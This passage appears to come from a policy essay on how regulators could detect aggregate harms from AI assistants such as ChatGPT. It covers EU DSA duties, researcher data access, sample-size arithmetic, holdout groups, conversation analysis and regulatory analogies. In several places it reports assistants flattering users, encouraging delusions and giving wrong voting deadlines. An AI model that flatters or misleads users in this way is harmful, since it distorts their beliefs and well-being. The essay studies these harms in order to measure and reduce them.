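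OpenAI must also consider risks to media pluralism, which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue include the effect of ChatGPT's choice of sources on publishers. This requirement could address the loss of visits to news sites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites TollBit research that found people clicked through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. TollBit has an interest in this result because it sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, but the other evidence also points to fewer click-throughs.

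The duty to offer a recommender system without profiling is hard to apply to a chatbot. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users turn off memory and open a temporary chat might satisfy it. But a person may still reveal their job, health worries and politics in a single conversation, and the assistant will use all of it. Turning off memory also wouldn't stop an assistant from flattering people, since the sycophantic assistant in the three-week trial had no memory of earlier conversations.

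Advertising is a newer concern. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets, on its free and cheapest tiers, which gives it some of the same reasons as a social media company to keep people using the product. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers, according to Slaughter and May. OpenAI will have to publish a repository of its ads, but it is unclear whether the repository must include the "context hints" that advertisers use to choose the conversations where their ads appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to require this because the hints could show whether a company had asked to advertise in conversations where people describe symptoms of an illness.

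### What researchers can request

Outside researchers get two rights to access ChatGPT's data once the duties apply. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or how well OpenAI reduces them. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to publicly available data on the service.

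The right to public data is much less useful for studying an assistant than a social network, because most conversations with an assistant are private. Useful requests will therefore mostly have to go through vetting, with protections for confidentiality and trade secrets. A vetted team might ask for anonymised counts of how often ChatGPT gave a wrong voting deadline, or for the results of trials that OpenAI ran before changing a model's personality. This data would be far more informative than outsiders' tests with scripted questions, which can't show what real voters asked. But OpenAI can only hand over data it has, so researchers can't get results from a long trial on loneliness if it never ran one.

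### How the DSA fits with the AI Act

ChatGPT will be subject to both the AI Act and the DSA, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two laws' duties "do not map neatly" onto each other. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication. If a company embeds a model in a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk rules apply to the model there. Regulators should then presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

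This arrangement works well if the DSA covers all of ChatGPT. OpenAI would then assess effects on well-being and elections under the DSA, and risks such as biological weapons mostly under the AI Act. The arrangement works less well if the DSA covers only search. Flattery in ordinary conversation would then fall outside the DSA, so the presumption shouldn't excuse OpenAI from considering it under the AI Act. But the AI Act applies only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Flattery may not be such a risk, in which case neither law would cover it.

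Enforcement, at least, is concentrated in one institution. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider, as well as those in very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. The AI Office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA against the largest services, so the Commission could compare what OpenAI reports about a model with what happens to the people who use it.

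However, these powers add no duties about aggregate harm. As an AI system, ChatGPT is still in the transparency tier, and inspectors can enforce only that tier's rules.

### Whether these rules close the gap

There is a good argument that current rules already cover harms that arise only in aggregate, at least for ChatGPT in Europe. The AI Act's tiers cover serious decisions about individuals, its model rules cover dangerous capabilities, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers effects that grow with the number of users. A test for hiring software doesn't need to detect a slight rise in loneliness if another law requires someone to look for it. Bassini sees ChatGPT's designation under the DSA as Europe's first answer to the lack of a law requiring companies to assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the app. Regulators have also shown they will apply the DSA to chatbots. X's assistant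 Grok was already under investigation when ChatGPT was designated, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

This argument is right that the tiers alone give a misleading picture of EU law, but it is less convincing about what the other rules will achieve. The DSA requires OpenAI to look for harm to well-being but doesn't specify how large an effect has to be before OpenAI must act. With feeds, this lack of a threshold has given companies a lot of influence over the result. Enforcement is also slow. Verfassungsblog puts a typical DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, and OpenAI would probably replace the model several times in that period.

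The gap is wider outside Europe. The thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the companies' frameworks are about disasters, so they would not cover the flattery or the wrong deadline. They probably would not cover the encouraged delusions either, even if there were thousands of victims, because each case would be a separate incident that the company could have prevented by changing the model.

Even in Europe, most assistants have not been through this process. Any assistant that searches the web could follow ChatGPT into it after reaching 45 million monthly search users, but a smaller one has no duty to assess systemic risks under the DSA. One reason is cost. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for one large platform ranging from $150 million, from the research arm of an industry group, to €260 million a year. Even a fraction of that could stop a new company from competing with OpenAI.

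The threshold works badly, though, when different assistants make the same mistake. Suppose five assistants each have 40 million search users in the EU, and all five take a registration deadline from the same unreliable website. Up to 200 million people could get the wrong date, and none of the five companies would have had to assess the risk.

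## How aggregate harm could be assessed

To find harms that use-based tiers miss, a regulator would have to check individual answers and also compare large groups of people, following them for months. This is mostly possible. The main obstacles are that small effects take very large studies to detect and that companies hold most of the data.

### Why ordinary tests are too small

Suppose a company runs a randomised trial to find out whether a new assistant makes people slightly more anxious. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly:

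n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the company wants to detect, in standard deviations. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives the other two numbers, which correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If d is 0.03, each group needs about 17,400 people. With 500 people per group, the smallest effect the company can reliably detect is about 0.18, six times as large.

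Most tests before a release involve no users. The company grades the model's answers, which can't show whether anyone became more anxious. Tests that do follow people are usually far too small to detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. The researchers compared an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of the user from a survey, and one with neither. They had planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.03 would have taken a hundred times as many.

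Small tests are still worth running because they can catch large problems. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model was making some conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

Detecting an effect also takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. With 17,400 people per group, an estimate of 0.03 has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 77,000 people per group, according to the formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026). A company can use smaller groups if it also measures everyone beforehand. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.8, about 6,300 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.03.

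### Five methods

| Method | Harm it can detect | Who has to supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Long trial with many sessions | Repeated exposure of one person | Researchers and volunteers, with access to the real product |
| Staged release by region | Interaction within communities, and tiny shifts if there are enough communities | The company, plus surveys in each region |
| Long-term holdout group | Repeated exposure and tiny shifts | The company |
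| Analysis of real conversations | Rare severe failures and shared error | The company |
| Simulation | None by itself, but it can suggest how repeated exposure or interaction might cause harm | Anyone with access to the model |

#### Long trials

A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why safety tests need to follow people over time. The longest controlled study it describes lasted twelve weeks.

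Longer trials lose more people. *Living with AI Companions* kept only 37% of its participants for a year, and about a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots by then. At that retention rate, a trial that needed 17,400 people per group at the end would have to start with about 47,000 per group.

The product may also change before the trial ends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a single trial provides evidence about one configuration of an AI system, not about AI in general. A year-long trial is therefore more useful if it tests a design choice that is likely to last, such as whether an assistant remembers past conversations, rather than one version of a model.

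The trial should include people who don't use the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues found that how close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but neither their study nor the MIT and OpenAI trial on loneliness had a group of non-users.

#### Staged release by region

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that field tests of AI could start small and gradually widen, as drug trials do. If a company randomly chose which towns got a product first, researchers could compare whole towns and capture some of the effects people have on each other.

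This takes more people because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other, so each extra person from a town adds less information. Researchers multiply the ordinary sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people they measure in each town and ICC is the share of the variation that lies between towns. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* points out that even a small ICC can matter a great deal when m is large.

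If researchers measure 1,000 people per town and the ICC is only 0.01, they need 11 times as many people, or about 192,000 in each group, spread over 192 towns. Measuring more people per town hardly helps, because they would still need at least 174 towns in each group. Randomising the EU's 27 countries would be much worse, because even with the same ICC it could detect only effects of about 0.11 or more.

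An effect is easier to detect, though, if friends amplify it. An effect that doubled to 0.06 when everyone in town had the product could be detected with only a quarter as many towns. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* reports that other studies have already randomised Reddit communities and municipalities, and suggests coordinating large experiments at the EU level. Such trials are probably the best way to study interaction within communities.

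#### Holdout groups

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group, by then nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how ranking changed the audience for politicians' tweets. In six of seven countries, ranking favoured the largest mainstream party on the right over its counterpart on the left. In Canada, for example, it increased the audience for Conservatives' tweets by 167% and for Liberals' by 43%. The researchers found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

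The Twitter study measured what people saw but not their attitudes. If 2% of the holdout group and an equal number of other users had answered a survey, Twitter could have detected a difference in attitudes as small as about 0.02 standard deviations.

People in the holdout group still saw tweets that others had found through the ranked feed, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. Twitter also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to the experiment, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any single algorithm. And if some people left because they disliked the chronological feed, those who stayed may not have been typical.

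A company could do the same with an assistant by withholding memory or advertising from 1% of users. That would have been eight million ChatGPT users in October 2025. With another eight million for comparison, and access to health records, researchers could detect a 14% rise in an illness that affects one person in 10,000 each year. Linking chatbot accounts to health records would raise privacy problems.

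Holdout groups seem the most promising way to find slow or tiny effects, because they are large and their members use the product in their ordinary lives. But only the company can create one, so a regulator would have to require it.

#### Analysis of real conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name for studying conversations without having people read them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. The tool has exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

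In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. That is accurate enough to estimate how many people ask about their health, but with a similar error rate, misclassified conversations would far outnumber real cases of a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. Discarding small groups could also hide a rare failure. To address this, Sharma and colleagues also had a model rate the severity of individual conversations, though their initial filter still missed about one in ten moderate or severe cases.

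These methods show what an assistant wrote but seldom what happened to the user afterwards. Tracking one person's decline over several months would require linking their conversations, which is much more intrusive.

Outsiders can look for errors that AI assistants share by asking every major assistant the same question in many wordings, which requires no private data. But they would still need the companies to tell them how many people had asked that question.

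*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) proposes monitoring ChatGPT's effects through public Reddit posts, which doesn't require OpenAI's cooperation. This could reveal a sudden change that many users notice, such as the increase in ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. It is less likely to reveal loneliness that people haven't connected with a chatbot.

#### Simulation

Researchers can have language models play users, which lets them study conversations that would be too dangerous to try on real people. But most simulations cover only a few sessions, and Mitchell and colleagues note that longer ones are less realistic. Simulations also can't reveal kinds of harm that are absent from the models' training data.

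A simulation can show whether an assistant becomes steadily more certain that a user's friend is untrustworthy, but not whether a real user would end the friendship. As Li and colleagues point out, simulated distress is not evidence about human distress. Simulation is therefore best for deciding what to test on people, or for estimating how an effect researchers have already measured might spread.

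### Environmental law

If a company wants to build a tenth factory on a river, EU rules on environmental impact assessment require it to consider the factory's effects together with those of existing and approved projects. The tenth factory may pollute no more than the first, but the river may be unable to absorb the additional pollution. By the same logic, the developer of an app that reduces a teenager's sleep by six minutes would have to consider the app's effect on teenagers who already lose sleep to nine other apps.

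Smuha proposes borrowing three kinds of remedy from environmental law. The first is public oversight, including published impact assessments that anyone can comment on. The largest platforms already have to assess their risks, so the main change for them would be the public comments. Commenters could point out harms that a company had overlooked, but their comments wouldn't show how large those harms were.

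Her second proposal is public monitoring, by a body that would do for AI what the European Environment Agency does for the environment. This seems the most useful of the three. Without needing any company's permission, such a body could ask a large sample of people in every country the same questions each year about their sleep, their friendships and the AI products they use. The surveys would provide a baseline if a platform later changed its ranking for everybody, though they wouldn't prove what caused any change in the answers.

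Smuha also wants people to have rights to information, participation and access to the courts without having to prove that they suffered harm themselves. This would help when a practice harms millions of people, but each of them too little to sue. She mainly has public authorities in mind, but suggests exploring similar rights for private systems that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media. The final AI Act, unlike the draft she criticised, lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but this doesn't help if the feed is lawful.

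The comparison with pollution is weakest on measurement. Smuha acknowledges that damage to democracy or the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking these interests into more concrete parts, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. A company can also change its ranking system every week, whereas a factory changes slowly.

### Chemicals law

US pesticide law requires regulators to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. A standard method is to divide a person's exposure to each chemical by its safe limit and add up the results. A total above 1 is a reason for concern. Three pesticides, each at 40% of its limit, add up to 1.2, so together they are a concern even though each is within its own limit.

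This approach would work well for several apps that each reduce sleep a little, if there were an agreed limit. But nobody has established a safe dose of flattery or angry posts. Apps also compete for the same free time, so if a regulator restricted one, teenagers might switch to another, whereas removing one pesticide from an apple doesn't increase the others.

### Monitoring of medicines

Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to regulators after a medicine goes on sale. Analysts look for reactions that people report unusually often with a particular drug. The regulator can then order a study, change the warnings or withdraw the drug. A similar system could work for an AI assistant's rare severe failures, since families and doctors often notice a psychotic crisis.

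Reports are much less useful when the harm is already common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. A doctor couldn't have told from one patient's heart attack whether Vioxx was responsible. The same is true of loneliness, which has many causes and which few people would think to report as a side effect.

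*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes adapting the monitoring of medicines to AI. It would compare users with others at a similar stage of life, because longer sessions may be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents. This could help find slow harms that an overall average would hide. However, it would escalate findings based on their severity rather than their number, so one grave incident could prompt action when many minor ones would not, which is much the same problem as with use-based tiers.

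### When an assessment should start

Existing laws mostly use the number of users or the amount of training computation as a trigger. User numbers work reasonably well for harms from tiny shifts, but for harms from repeated exposure, a better trigger would be the number of people who use a product for more than, say, two hours a day. Total hours of use would not distinguish a few heavy users from many people who open the app once a week.

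To assess the risk of shared error, a regulator could estimate the chance that two randomly chosen people rely on the same model, by squaring each model's share of users and adding the results. If five assistants each have a fifth of users, the chance is 20% when they all run on different models and 100% when they all run on the same one. Hours of use are a poor guide to shared error, because reading a wrong registration deadline takes a few seconds. Regulators should calculate the chance separately for each country, and also check whether different models rely on the same websites.

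The product's role matters too. Li and colleagues argue that a tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a persistent personal adviser. A long trial may be more warranted for an app with a million lonely users than for a spreadsheet assistant with 50 million users.

Crossing a threshold could at first trigger cheap requirements, such as keeping a holdout group and counting serious failures. The law shouldn't treat a product as harmful just because it crosses the threshold, but a regulator could order a longer trial if those measurements were worrying.

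### What a regulator could order

The remedy should depend on how the harm arises. If an assistant has given thousands of people the wrong voting deadline, the regulator could order the company to correct the answer and notify everyone who received it. For a rare but severe failure, it could require a fix and regular reports of the failure rate. If an assistant's memory of users makes it flatter them more, the company could turn memory off by default or let users correct what is stored about them. Limiting the length of conversations would do little to correct a false assumption that the assistant carries between conversations.

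When harm comes from AI systems interacting, a regulator may need to issue an order to several companies at once. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too sharply. The pauses applied to every trader, so the regulators didn't have to decide whose algorithm was to blame.

A remedy can also fail or make things worse. Li and colleagues warn, based on social media research, that showing people opposing views doesn't necessarily help. Where possible, the company should first introduce the change for a random half of users and compare their results with everyone else's. Changes that are cheap and easy to reverse need less evidence than withdrawing a product.

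### Cost and false alarms

Large trials can be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, and the average session took 26 minutes. At that rate, paying two groups of 17,400 people for one session a day would cost about $1.5 million over five days. Over a year it would cost about $110 million, which few companies could afford.

Other methods are much cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that using Clio to analyse 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Members of a holdout group already use the product, so the company doesn't have to pay them to take part, although it may lose revenue if they use the product less. A regulator could therefore start with these methods and reserve long trials for products that reach a great many people or play an intimate role in users' lives.

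A more serious objection is that, with enough data, a regulator could find something wrong with any popular product. If it tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the product had no effect. With eight million people in each group, it could also detect a real effect as small as 0.0014 standard deviations, which is a tenth of a millimetre in men's height.

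The regulator would have to decide in advance which outcomes to test and how large an effect would matter. It should also measure benefits in the same experiment. If people whose assistant had no memory slept slightly better but took much longer to finish their work, removing memory might leave them worse off.

### Privacy

Monitoring for harm can become a reason to collect sensitive information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in Clio's final summaries when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, but they say Clio can't formally guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could leak from such summaries.

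Stronger privacy protection makes rare harms harder to count. In a simple form of local differential privacy, each user's device tosses a virtual coin before reporting whether something happened. On heads, it reports the truth. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. No single report reveals much, but researchers can correct for the coin tosses across the whole group. With a million users, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points. That is precise enough to measure a common problem such as poor sleep, but not one that affects 0.076% of people. Estimating that rate to within about a quarter of its true value would take 100 million users.

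Harms that build up in one person could be assessed with a panel of volunteers who agree to share their conversation history, which would be less intrusive than linking everyone's conversations. Volunteers may not be typical, but accepting that limitation is reasonable because it avoids giving a regulator access to millions of private conversations.

### Lawful speech

A government could use these assessments to influence what people say and think, for example by describing growing support for the opposition as a systemic harm. Because lawful persuasion isn't a harm at any scale, the law should limit a regulator's orders to harms that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

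A public body could still publish research on polarisation, but it would have no power to make a company reverse a change in lawful opinion. Platforms could choose to use the research, and voters could judge it for themselves.

The research body would need to be independent of the government as well as the companies. *The Watchtower Imperative* requires financial independence from companies, but it would also send findings to national cybersecurity agencies. Sending them findings about hacking makes sense, but they have no good reason to receive data on people's politics or loneliness.
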